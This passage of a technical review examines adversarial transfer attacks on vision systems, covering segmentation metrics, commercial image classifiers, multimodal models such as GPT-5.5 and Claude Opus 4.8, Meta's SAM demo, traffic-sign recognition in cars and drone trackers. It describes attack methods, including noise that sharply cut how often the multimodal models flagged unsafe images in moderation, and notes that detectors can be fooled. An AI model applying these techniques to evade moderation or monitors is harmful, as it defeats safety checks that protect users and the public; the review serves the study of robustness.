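Under attack, SEA-AT-Tiny keeps almost half of its pooled score and scores more than five times as high as the PSPNet. But its image-wise score falls by 82%, to the same low level as the PSPNet's. Halmosi and colleagues think SEA-AT models have learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones. In one of their examples, the attacks remove several small birds from the label map but leave a large bird fairly intact.

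Image-wise averages are biased too, because they give the background extra weight. Most Pascal VOC images contain the background and only a few kinds of object, so the background counts for a large part of each image's score, but it is only one of 21 classes in the pooled score. A model that still labels the background correctly under attack can therefore get a misleadingly high image-wise score, which is probably why the PSPNet's image-wise score is higher than its pooled score. When the researchers left the background out, the image-wise scores under attack fell to 7.3 for SEA-AT-Tiny and 3.6 for the PSPNet.

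These were white-box attacks, so they don't prove that transferred noise also removes small objects first. That seems likely, though, because a small object covers fewer pixels for the model to use. With little extra work, a tester can calculate both scores from the same label maps, along with a separate score for objects of each size.

Averaging over models can hide as much as averaging over pixels. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack on SAM 3 and related models lowered mIoU on the SA-CO images from 78.42% to 3.96%, and conclude that "the model nearly fails to segment the target". Both figures match the average over three models with text prompts, but one of the three, EfficientSAM3, still scored 11.2% after the attack.

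A small drop can also mean that the attack was weak. Halmosi and colleagues tested an adversarially trained DeepLabv3 model on Cityscapes, where it had an image-wise score of 49.6 without an attack. DAG, one of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues compared with GenSeg, lowered the score to 45.3 in one setting, so a tester who used only that attack would have called the model robust. Another attack lowered it to 0.6, and all ten attacks together lowered it to 0.02. The drop under any one attack is only a lower limit on how vulnerable the model is.

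### Counting changed labels

Many papers report how often an attack succeeds, and "success" has several meanings. For classifiers, Jeong and colleagues define four rates:

- Accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly under attack.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally correct images that the attack makes wrong.
- The fooling rate (FR) is again the share of all images whose label changes.
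- The accidental correction rate (ACR) is the share of originally wrong images that the attack makes right.

They introduced the last of these themselves, because the attack success rate leaves out images that the noise happens to repair. With p for the accuracy on clean images, three of the rates obey a simple equation:

accuracy under attack = p(1 − ASR) + (1 − p)ACR

The first term covers the correct labels that survive, and the second covers the mistakes that the attack repairs. The equation makes it possible to check published tables. One row in the 2025 preprint gives results for LTP, the feature attack by Nakka and Salzmann, on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 200 classes. Clean accuracy is 86.91%. Under attack, the table gives an accuracy of 48.74%, an ASR of 45.32%, an FR of 8.75% and an ACR of 49.31%. But these numbers can't all be right:

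0.8691 × 0.5468 + 0.1309 × 0.4931 = 54.0%

That is more than five points above the accuracy in the table. The fooling rate is also impossible. Out of 1,000 images the model labels 869 correctly, and the attack makes 394 of those wrong, so at least 39.4% of all labels must have changed. Exchanging the last two rates solves both problems:

0.8691 × 0.5468 + 0.1309 × 0.0875 = 48.7%

Per 1,000 images, the attack then breaks 394 correct labels, repairs 11 wrong ones and changes about 88 from one wrong label to another.

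The version published at ICLR has the same row, and another of its tables confirms that the values were swapped. In that table, Jeong and colleagues give the attack they built on an average FR of 47.76% and an average ACR of 10.58% over birds, cars and aircraft. Averaging that attack's columns in the main table gives the same two numbers, but with FR and ACR reversed. The rows that list the improvement from their own method seem to be in the right columns, so the error doesn't affect their claim to have strengthened the attacks. But it would mislead a reader about the new measure, because LTP appears in the printed table to repair about half of the bird model's mistakes, when the true figure is about one in eleven.

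For the relativistic attack by Naseer and colleagues, the accuracy in the table also differs from the value calculated with the equation by two to five points on all three datasets, whichever order the last two columns are in. This attack appears to gain the most from the new method, with accuracy falling by a further 17 points on birds and 23 on aircraft. Those gains need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

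A success rate for segmentation attacks could count images, objects or pixels. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) counts pixels. Its attacks succeeded on at least 96% of the pixels in each image on the model they were made for, but they rarely transferred to other models. Song and colleagues instead count lost mIoU points, so the average gain of 8.55% they report for SegTrans presumably means 8.55 points. Tests of online services use still other definitions, so success rates can't be compared unless their criteria are stated.

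### Ruined masks and plausible ones

Attacks that lower the segmentation score most tend to produce implausible label maps, with patches of road in the sky and buildings scattered over the street. Chen, Wang and Crandall point out in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2022) that such damage makes an attack easy to spot. An automatic check could also catch it, for instance by comparing each frame with the one before.

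They therefore built a generative attack that changes only chosen labels. One version makes people vanish, another adds people who aren't there, and a third does both, so that people seem to have moved. To make a person vanish convincingly, the attack aims to give each of the person's pixels the model's second most likely label, so that a pedestrian in front of a wall is labelled as wall. During training, the generator shares its backbone with an extra branch that learns to label the original image correctly, which should help the attack leave the labels in the rest of the scene unchanged.

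Chen and colleagues measured success with two rates. The "manipulated" rate is the share of targeted pixels that took the intended label, and the "preserved" rate is the share of all other pixels that kept theirs. The attacker had a budget of 10 and full access to the FCN model under attack.

| Aim of the attack | Cityscapes: manipulated / preserved | BDD100K: manipulated / preserved | Mapillary: manipulated / preserved |
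|---|---|---|---|
| Remove people | 74.7% / 91.4% | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.4% / 96.4% |
| Add people | 91.3% / 92.8% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 78.7% / 88.6% |
| Move people | 67.7% / 88.7% | 66.5% / 90.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

The attack was less stealthy than its name suggests. When used to remove people from Cityscapes segmentations, it failed to give about a quarter of their pixels the intended label, and parts of the figures are still visible in the example masks. It also changed the predicted labels of 8.6% of the other pixels, or roughly 45,000 pixels per image at the resolution tested.

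They also tried generators trained on one street dataset against models trained on another and report success rates of 93% to 97%. These rates aren't split between manipulated and preserved pixels. If they cover all pixels, they are weak evidence that the attack worked, because people usually take up a small part of a street scene and an attack that changed nothing would also score well over 90%.

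An attack that erases pedestrians would barely lower mIoU, even if it worked perfectly. Suppose a Cityscapes model's IoU for people falls from 80% to 20% while the other 18 classes hardly change. The mIoU then falls by 60/19, or about 3.2 points. That is less than the 4.7-point drop that Jeong and colleagues' baseline attack caused in its targets at a budget of 2, the faintest noise they tried. A tester who ranked attacks by mIoU would therefore put this one near the bottom, though it could well be the most dangerous for a car. Whether the car would fail to brake depends on the rest of its system.

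For this reason, a stress test should also report scores for the most important classes and whether a monitor would have detected the attack. Some monitors check the model's output for signs of interference instead of judging whether the scene makes sense. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) give each class a binary code that differs from every other class's code in half of the positions, and the model predicts each position separately. On a clean image the predictions nearly fit a valid code or a mixture of codes, but under attack they tend to be inconsistent with one another. The monitor raises an alarm when the inconsistencies look unusual. In principle, this could also catch a false mask that looks plausible.

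Monitors also have limits. Görnhardt and colleagues note that an earlier detector, trained on images attacked with FGSM, did poorly against other kinds of attack. Halmosi and colleagues write that an attacker who knows about a detection method can often design noise that fools both the model and the detector.

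## Do transfer attacks work on online image services?

Transfer attacks work on online image services, but published success rates range from a few per cent to 95%. These services run private models, but an attacker controls every pixel of the uploaded file and can therefore add faint noise to the whole image, which is rarely feasible when attacking a camera. Most of the evidence is on services that classify or describe pictures, with far less on those that return segmentation masks.

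### Four commercial classifiers

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent attacked images to the classification services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They combined nine standard attacks with surrogates that differed in design, depth, pre-training and training data, which gave 180 settings. In each setting they attacked the same 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 attacked images. They ran a second test with 200 photographs of faces, asking every service except Google's for the person's gender.

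The perturbation budget was large, at 10% of the pixel range (about 25.5/255). The researchers concede that people can notice "some mild noise patterns" at this level and describe their experiments as a stress test.

Scoring the results was harder than in a laboratory because the services return several labels and use their own vocabulary. For a clean picture of a baseball, Amazon's service returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Scoring only the top label would count this as a mistake. Mao and colleagues therefore reviewed each service's labels for the clean images and listed by hand the ones they would accept for each class. They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, which give many labels low confidence.

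An attacked image counted as misclassified only if no acceptable label remained above the threshold. It counted as matched if the surrogate's wrong label, or an equivalent, appeared above the threshold. A matched image was not necessarily misclassified, since a service can return the right and wrong labels together. The table gives the averages over the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates, and the result of a separate test with random noise.

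| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results, because the figures depend on ten classes and on hand-made lists of labels. The misclassification rate also includes any images the service would have got wrong without an attack. In the gender test, average error rates ranged from about 3% to 12%.

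On all four services, the random noise did more damage than the average attack. It changed every pixel value by the full 25.5 steps, up or down at random. For each image, the researchers drew new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. They used the surrogate only for this check, not to compute gradients.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attacks, since several of the nine look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate and so use little of the budget. But FGSM, a one-step attack that also changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, reached only about 31% on Google, according to the researchers' regression for an ordinary ResNet surrogate. At this budget, much of the damage may come from degrading the picture. Consistent with this, the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the average strength of the noise, but at most 0.41 with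 the largest change to any pixel value.

### Laboratory findings that failed

Several results from laboratory tests did not hold on the services. Earlier researchers had found that noise made on VGG classifiers transfers widely, while noise made on other designs mostly works against models of the same family. On the services, no design was best overall. Simpler surrogates had also seemed better in the laboratory, but on the services ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects. The 16-layer VGG surrogate beat both the shallower and the deeper VGGs by about 8 percentage points.

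Another laboratory method was to continue the attack until the surrogate gave the wrong label a much higher raw score than the other labels. Widening this gap often failed to help on the services. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities predicted success better. The size of a raw-score gap means little when comparing surrogates, because multiplying all of a network's raw scores by ten makes the gap ten times as large without changing any label.

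Pre-training the surrogates lowered the misclassification rate by about 2 points but raised the matching rate by about 2 points. If pre-training simply made a surrogate more like the target, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between models is too vague to guide the choice of surrogate.

One laboratory finding did hold. FGSM caused misclassifications 7 percentage points more often than PGD, its iterative version, and 12 points more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is very strong in white-box tests.

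### Why one study found 23% and another 85%

*StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) reports a much higher success rate against Google's service. The attack varies the style of the surrogate's features while computing the noise. At an early layer, it replaces the mean and spread of each feature map with a random mixture taken from other images, which roughly corresponds to changing colours and textures but keeping the objects. Each step combines the gradients of the original surrogate and ten such variants, so the noise depends less on how the surrogate responds to one style. StyLess succeeded on 85.2% of images, compared with 75.6% for the attack it builds on.

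| | Mao and colleagues | Liang and Xiao |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 200, from 10 ImageNet classes | 1,000, from all ImageNet classes |
| Surrogate | Trained or fine-tuned on the 10 classes | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet |
| Budget | About 25.5/255 | 16/255 |
| Attacks | Nine standard ones | Combined transfer techniques, with and without StyLess |
| Success means | No acceptable label above 50% confidence | The top label changed |
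| Rate on Google | 23.2% on average | 75.6% and 85.2% |

The success criterion probably explains part of the difference. The noise budget can't explain it, because the study with the higher rate used fainter noise. If an attack on the baseball picture merely pushed "Sphere" above "Sports", Liang and Xiao would count a success because the top label changed, but Mao and colleagues would not as long as "Baseball" stayed above the threshold. With a large vocabulary of overlapping labels, even harmless noise could reorder the first few. Liang and Xiao do not report how often random noise changed Google's top label, so it is unclear how much of their 75.6% baseline reflects such reordering.

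Success also depends strongly on the choice of attack. The 23% figure averages weak attacks with strong ones. In Mao and colleagues' regression on their VGG results, the misclassification rate on Google is about 16% for the Carlini-Wagner attack on an 11-layer surrogate and about 45% for FGSM on a 16-layer one. None of their nine attacks used the transfer techniques that Liang and Xiao combined, which include momentum and random resizing, shifting and scaling of the image. In Liang and Xiao's laboratory tests, a plain iterative attack made on ResNet-50 caused another classifier, Inception-v3, to misclassify 46.2% of images, and the combined techniques raised this to 96.2%.

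Google's service was still harder to fool than any of the ordinary classifiers in those laboratory tests, on which the combined attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. The attack succeeded 75.6% of the time on Google, slightly below its lowest rate against three adversarially trained models, 77.8%. Separating the effect of the criterion from that of the attack would require scoring the same responses under both criteria, which could be done with a service's saved responses and no further uploads.

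### Closed multimodal models

Multimodal models such as GPT-4o answer questions about a picture in words. Researchers usually test them with a targeted attack, which adds noise meant to make the model describe a different picture that the attacker has chosen, such as a market scene instead of a dog. Getting that description is stronger evidence that the attack works than a changed label, because random noise may confuse a model but won't make it describe the chosen picture.

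In 2025, targeted attacks began to work on leading commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three versions of CLIP, a public encoder that places images and captions in a common feature space. At each of 300 steps, their attack takes a random crop covering at least half of the attacked image, enlarges it, and moves the crop's features towards those of the target picture. Because every crop has to resemble the target, recognisable details build up within the noise. Most attacks failed without this cropping.

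With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95% of images for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and on 94% for o1, a reasoning model. AttackVLM, an older attack that also used CLIP, succeeded on 2% for GPT-4o. The new attack succeeded on 78% of images for Gemini 2.0, but on only 29% for Claude 3.5 and 37% for Claude 3.7.

The criterion for success was fairly lenient. The target model described both the attacked image and the chosen picture, a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.3 counted. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each chosen picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's description of the attacked image contained at least one keyword in 82% of cases, but all of them in only 13%. Lowering the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 4/255 reduced the success rate from 82% to 26% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 1% on Claude 3.5.

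Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested newer models with a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. They reran the earlier attack and compared it with their own, O-Attack, using the same three surrogates and budget of 16/255.

| Developer | Attack by Li and colleagues, 2025 models, threshold 0.3 | Same attack, 2026 models, threshold 0.5 | O-Attack, 2026 models, threshold 0.5 |
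|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% | GPT-5.4: 29.1% | GPT-5.4: 77.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Gemini 3.1: 38.2% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 29% | Claude 4.6: 42.8% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% |

The drop from 95% to 29% doesn't prove that OpenAI's models became more robust, since the threshold also became stricter. The old attack did better on the newer Claude model despite the stricter threshold, so Claude's apparent resistance in 2025 did not last. The table may not cover each developer's largest model, because the documents Nie and colleagues cite describe Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

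O-Attack makes three main changes. It matches features from several late layers of CLIP instead of only the last, because similarity between CLIP and two open multimodal models was not highest at the last layer. It uses captions as well as pictures, moving the attacked image towards a caption of the chosen picture and away from a caption of the original. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step, and penalises noise that works well on some surrogates and views of the image but poorly on others:

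minimise −μ + λσ²

Here μ is the average similarity to the target over all surrogates and views, σ² is its variance, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The full loss has one such term for pictures and another for captions. Leaving out the captions lowered the average success rate on six commercial models from 81.4% to 64.2%.

Some of that 81.4% may come from tuning. Nie and colleagues compared four schedules for switching off parts of the surrogates, and the one they adopted beat the others by at least 5.6 points on the same six models. If they chose it because of those results, an attacker without access to the comparison might do somewhat worse. The average also falls with a smaller perturbation budget, to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

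The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at length first. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models were no harder to fool, and suggested that these models share vision components with the ordinary versions. More reasoning can't easily correct an answer if the image features it starts from are already wrong.

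Nie and colleagues also asked the two newest models to moderate pictures containing violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The attack reduced the share flagged as unsafe from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Moderation is a practical use where the uploader has a motive to attack and full control of the file.

Other methods have had similar success. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, match middle-layer features, starting with a coarse version of the chosen picture and moving to sharper ones. They report better transfer than seven earlier attacks on twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses one fixed noise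 pattern for each chosen picture. On images the pattern wasn't made for, the attack succeeded 61.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0.

AnyAttack, which trains a generator on a large collection of images, has done much worse. It reached 42% on GPT-4o in tests by Li and colleagues, and averaged 2.1% over ten commercial models in tests by Nie and colleagues, compared with 77.1% for O-Attack. But O-Attack needs about four minutes per image on one graphics card, which is slower than using a generator. A generator like GenSeg's might still damage a segmentation service despite AnyAttack's low rate, because making a model describe a particular picture is harder than making it give a wrong answer.

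### A public segmentation service

*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (Shen, Li and Wang, 2024) tests transferred attacks on Meta's public SAM demo, which accepts uploaded pictures. The attack hides an object no matter where the user clicks within a chosen rectangle. It computes the noise for a grid of click points, since covering every pixel would take too long. To improve transfer, it randomly strengthens and weakens the image's fine and coarse patterns at each step and averages the resulting updates.

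In the laboratory, the researchers used the smallest SAM model to generate noise, capped at 8/255, and tested it on the largest. They measured the overlap (mIoU) between the outlines the same model drew on the attacked and clean images. It was 9.3%, compared with 40.8% for a version of the attack without the random changes. Results varied widely across models derived from SAM, with an overlap of 29.5% for the largest HQ-SAM, which is close to SAM in design, and 57.0% for MobileSAM, a small version for phones.

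The low scores for another derivative, EfficientSAM, may have little to do with the attack. The overlap for one version was 11.8% at a noise budget of 2/255 and 11.4% at 16/255, so an eightfold increase made almost no difference. Something else probably kept the score low, such as outlines that were already unstable without any noise.

Shen and colleagues tested the online service on a few hand-picked images and judged the outlines by eye, because the web interface made a larger test impractical. Some attacks worked, but not at every point in the rectangle, and the researchers concluded that the service was more robust than their local models. They suggest that countermeasures or image preprocessing may explain the difference.

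Because the test has no success rate and its images weren't chosen at random, it shows only that such an attack can succeed on a working segmentation service, not how often. It is also little evidence about services whose model is unknown, because the noise was generated from SAM, the same model the public demonstration runs.

### What happens to the noise after an upload

A service may shrink, enlarge or compress a picture before its model processes it. Shrinking often averages neighbouring pixels. If each block of four pixels becomes one, noise of +8, −8, −8 and +8 averages to zero and disappears, while noise of +8 on all four pixels survives in full. Random speckle of 8 steps typically shrinks to about 4. Noise with broad patterns should survive better than fine speckle. This may favour GenSeg, because it blurs its generator's output.

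JPEG compression has a less predictable effect, because it removes much of the finest noise but can amplify some of the rest. It splits the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If the step is 40, noise that adds a pattern with a strength of 15 to a flat area is rounded to zero. But if the picture already contained that pattern with a strength of 10, the noise raises it to 25, which rounds up to 40.

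Many attacks favour noise that works at several image sizes, even though that isn't their purpose. Liang and Xiao's combined attack resizes images at random, and Li and colleagues crop and enlarge them, in both cases to improve transfer between models. The success of these attacks on commercial models shows that ordinary processing of uploads doesn't reliably remove such noise. However, Li and colleagues used pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, which a service has little reason to shrink. A phone photograph has millions of pixels, and shrinking it might remove much more of any noise made at full size.

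When a transferred attack fails on a service, the output doesn't show whether the model was robust to the noise or the service's image processing removed it. The SAM demonstration would make these causes easier to separate, because Meta publishes the model's weights. A tester could generate white-box noise for each public version of SAM, confirm that it ruins the outline locally, and then upload the attacked images. If they all failed online, processing would be the likely cause. For a service with a private model, a tester can at least resize and compress the attacked images and try them on other local models to measure how much those steps weaken the noise.

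## Do transfer attacks work on cars and other camera systems?

Transfer attacks have fooled some commercial cars and drones, but much less reliably than they fool research models. In the broadest test on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. Someone attacking a car has to get the pattern into the image through the camera, rather than by uploading a file.

### How an attacker reaches the image

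An attacker can change the scene, put something on the lens, or break into the data path between the camera and the model. Only breaking into the data path allows faint noise over the whole image, like GenSeg's. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) argues that an attacker with that much access could attack the system more effectively in other ways. For example, they could replace the live video with a recording of an empty road. Anything stuck on the lens is badly out of focus, so it can add soft blobs but no fine pattern, and the attacker needs physical access to the car to put it there.

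Researchers therefore mostly change the scene, using printed patches or posters. A patch can contain any colours, but it covers only a small part of the picture, about 2% to 9% in the street-scene tests described here. It also has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. The usual method, expectation over transformation, trains the patch δ on many randomly altered views:

maximise the average of L(f(x with t(δ) pasted in), y) over images x and random changes t

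Each transformation t changes the patch's size, position or brightness. Optimizing over these changes produces one fixed pattern, like a universal perturbation. A generator that adapts its noise to each image loses that advantage, because a printed patch can't change between video frames.

### Patches against driving segmentation

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested white-box patch attacks in three increasingly realistic settings. They pasted patches into Cityscapes photographs, placed them on billboards in the driving simulator CARLA, and printed one as a poster and filmed it from a car.

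They trained one kind of patch in a fixed position and a second with random changes of view. For a third, they used the simulator's geometry to fit the patch to one particular billboard. The table shows the loss in mIoU points compared with a random patch of the same size. The billboard results are averages over three places in the simulated town.

| Model | Photograph, fixed position | Photograph, random views | Billboard, fixed position | Billboard, random views | Billboard, fitted to the place |
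|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The patches that worked best in photographs had almost no effect when shown on a billboard. Even the fitted patches lowered the models' scores by at most 13 points in any one place, although the billboard measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres.

The printed poster measured 1 by 2 metres. It changed ICNet's labels over a considerable area around it, but not in distant parts of the picture. In their follow-up study, Rossolini and colleagues filmed the poster while driving towards it. They compared each frame with a copy in which the poster was painted white, and measured the share of pixels outside the poster whose labels differed. This share stayed below 15% in the earlier frames and rose as the car approached. Their detector, which checks for unusually strong activity inside the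 network, flagged only close-up frames, where the poster had the greatest effect.

Two patches can do more damage than one patch of the same total area. When Rossolini and colleagues split their largest patch in two, ICNet's score on Cityscapes fell to 21, compared with 43 for the single patch. Attacking a specific class was harder. A patch meant to erase pedestrians from any image lowered their IoU by 1 to 15 points, depending on the model. A patch meant to turn road into sidewalk lowered the IoU for road from 98 to 12 on DDRNet but only to 94 on ICNet.

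The damage may have tended to stay near the patch because the models tested were all convolutional. Many newer models use attention, which lets each part of the image draw on other parts. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, put a 150-by-150-pixel patch in the corner of each image and tried to make the model output a false label map for the whole scene. The overlap with the false map was 5.9% for a model without attention, 29.3% for one with attention limited to local windows, and 74.6% for one with global attention.

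*Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer by training a patch on each of seven Cityscapes models and pasting it into images for all seven. Compared with a random patch, each patch lowered the score of the model it was trained on by between 3.5 and 38.5 points. No patch lowered any other model's score by more than about 0.2 points, even when the two models were larger and smaller versions of the same design.

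The patches' failure to transfer is striking because whole-image noise often transfers between such models. One likely reason is that whole-image noise can disturb every region directly, while a patch can only affect distant pixels through the way the model combines context, which differs between designs. The patches were also made without techniques meant to improve transfer, such as training on several surrogate models at once. Still, these were digital patches, all in the centre of the image, and printing them would hardly have improved the result.

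Printed patches can work in simpler scenes. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a patch trained on simulated images made a model label a real cylinder as a cube. But the scene contained only simple shapes, and the patch was trained using that same model.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

The best evidence on commercial cars concerns traffic-sign recognition, which usually uses an object detector rather than a segmentation model. A detector draws a box around each sign and classifies it. An attacker can try to make the detector miss a real sign or report one that isn't there.

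In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the automotive supplier Harman showed that transfer attacks could work on a production system in a car. Without access to the car's model, they trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs, used them to design altered signs, and printed these at full size. They altered the signs only in shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear or sun damage. They at first expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer. In drive-by tests, some of the signs did fool the car consistently. They tested only one car, so the result doesn't show how common the weakness was.

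Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. One car recognised STOP signs, two recognised speed limits and one recognised both, giving five functions to attack. They tried to hide the signs with three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, all of which had transferred between research models in physical tests. They made each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and ran each of the 30 combinations of function, attack and surrogate three times.

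| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record didn't work on any of the cars. Both successes were against the same car's STOP-sign function and occurred in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. A tester could therefore have reported a success rate of 0% or 100%, depending on the car and the pattern.

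The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The original attack code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. The rebuilt attacks were about as strong as the originals or stronger on the surrogate models, so errors in rebuilding them probably don't explain the attacks' failures.

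Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack with a 30% chance of success in each run would still fail all three about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues think more runs would change little, since the system has several chances to detect the sign in each run. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure looks too high, because it counts all sales of five brands when the researchers tested only one model from each of four. Other models from the same brand may use different systems.

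### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Part of the gap between research models and cars may come from what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. These systems kept the sign in memory until the car had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds.

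With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If there are m independent moments and the attack has a chance x of succeeding at each:

chance of hiding a sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If each attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding the sign at all five succeeds 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time, while making a false one appear at least once succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of the time. The usual score, an average over frames, would be 50% for both attacks.

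An attack that works now will probably also work a moment later, because the sign, the light and the model change little from one second to the next, so the results at different moments aren't independent. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, both attacks would work 50% of the time. The formulas therefore probably exaggerate the difference between the attacks, though they should be right about which one works more often.

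The attack's success also depends on distance. In a white-box test, the SIB attack hid a STOP sign in 87.1% of frames on average, but in only 56.6% at a distance of 5 to 10 metres. Allowing for memory, Wang and colleagues estimate that it would hide the sign from the whole system 45.1% of the time. For transferred attacks on six research models, they estimate that SIB would hide a sign 12.4% of the time and make a false one appear 64.2% of the time. They did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so the 6.67% figure covers only hiding signs, which is harder.

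The low speed may have made hiding even harder. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to memorise it. It would reach the sign in about two seconds at 30 mph and about 13 seconds at 5 mph. By the formula, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would succeed 79% of the time at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. The rooftop results may therefore underestimate how often hiding attacks work at normal speeds, at least on the three cars with a memory.

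Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, however. All six attacks failed on the STOP-sign function of the one car without memory, and the car that missed the sign had memory. Differences between the surrogates and the cars' own models probably explain much of the rest.

### From a missed sign to a driving error

A model can make many mistakes without the car doing anything wrong. Researchers call an attack's effect on the model its model-level success, and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour its system-level success. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both for attacks on STOP signs. They filmed printed signs at distances of 4 to 45 metres and recorded how often four detectors found them. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control.

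The most successful attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%. Yet the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with all five combinations of attack and detector. It needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had picked up the sign before the car had to brake.

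The 71.2% figure is also misleading. It is the share of frames in which the detector missed the attacked sign, averaged over nine distance ranges. By the same calculation, the detector missed an unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, because it found no signs beyond 20 metres. The attack added only about 5 percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

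The earlier attacks failed partly because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, so their failure didn't prove that the simulated car was safe. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for how large the sign looks at each distance and where the car has to brake. This raised the rate of STOP-sign violations by around 70 percentage points.

Other attacks have affected driving more directly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centering system steer the car out of its lane before a driver could react. It also argues for tests on real hardware in a closed loop, where the vehicle's response changes what its camera sees next.

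### Drones and small robots

In a closed loop, where a model's output affects what the camera sees next, a small error can grow. A drone that follows a person typically adjusts its distance to keep the box around that person the same size in its picture. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the tracking model draw the box too small, so the drone flies closer as if the person were moving away. The pattern was trained to keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches, until someone can catch the drone with a net gun or it crashes into the umbrella.

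When Xie and colleagues had full access to the tracking model, their attack succeeded every time on a drone they had built. They also tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without access to the drones' models. In demonstrations, the umbrella led to these drones being captured or crashing. Several of the same researchers also found that most sign attacks failed on commercial cars.

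The type of system attacked may explain some of the difference. The person with the umbrella can keep it pointed at the drone, which continually adjusts its distance based on the latest bounding box, but a car that stores a detected sign in memory can ignore later errors.

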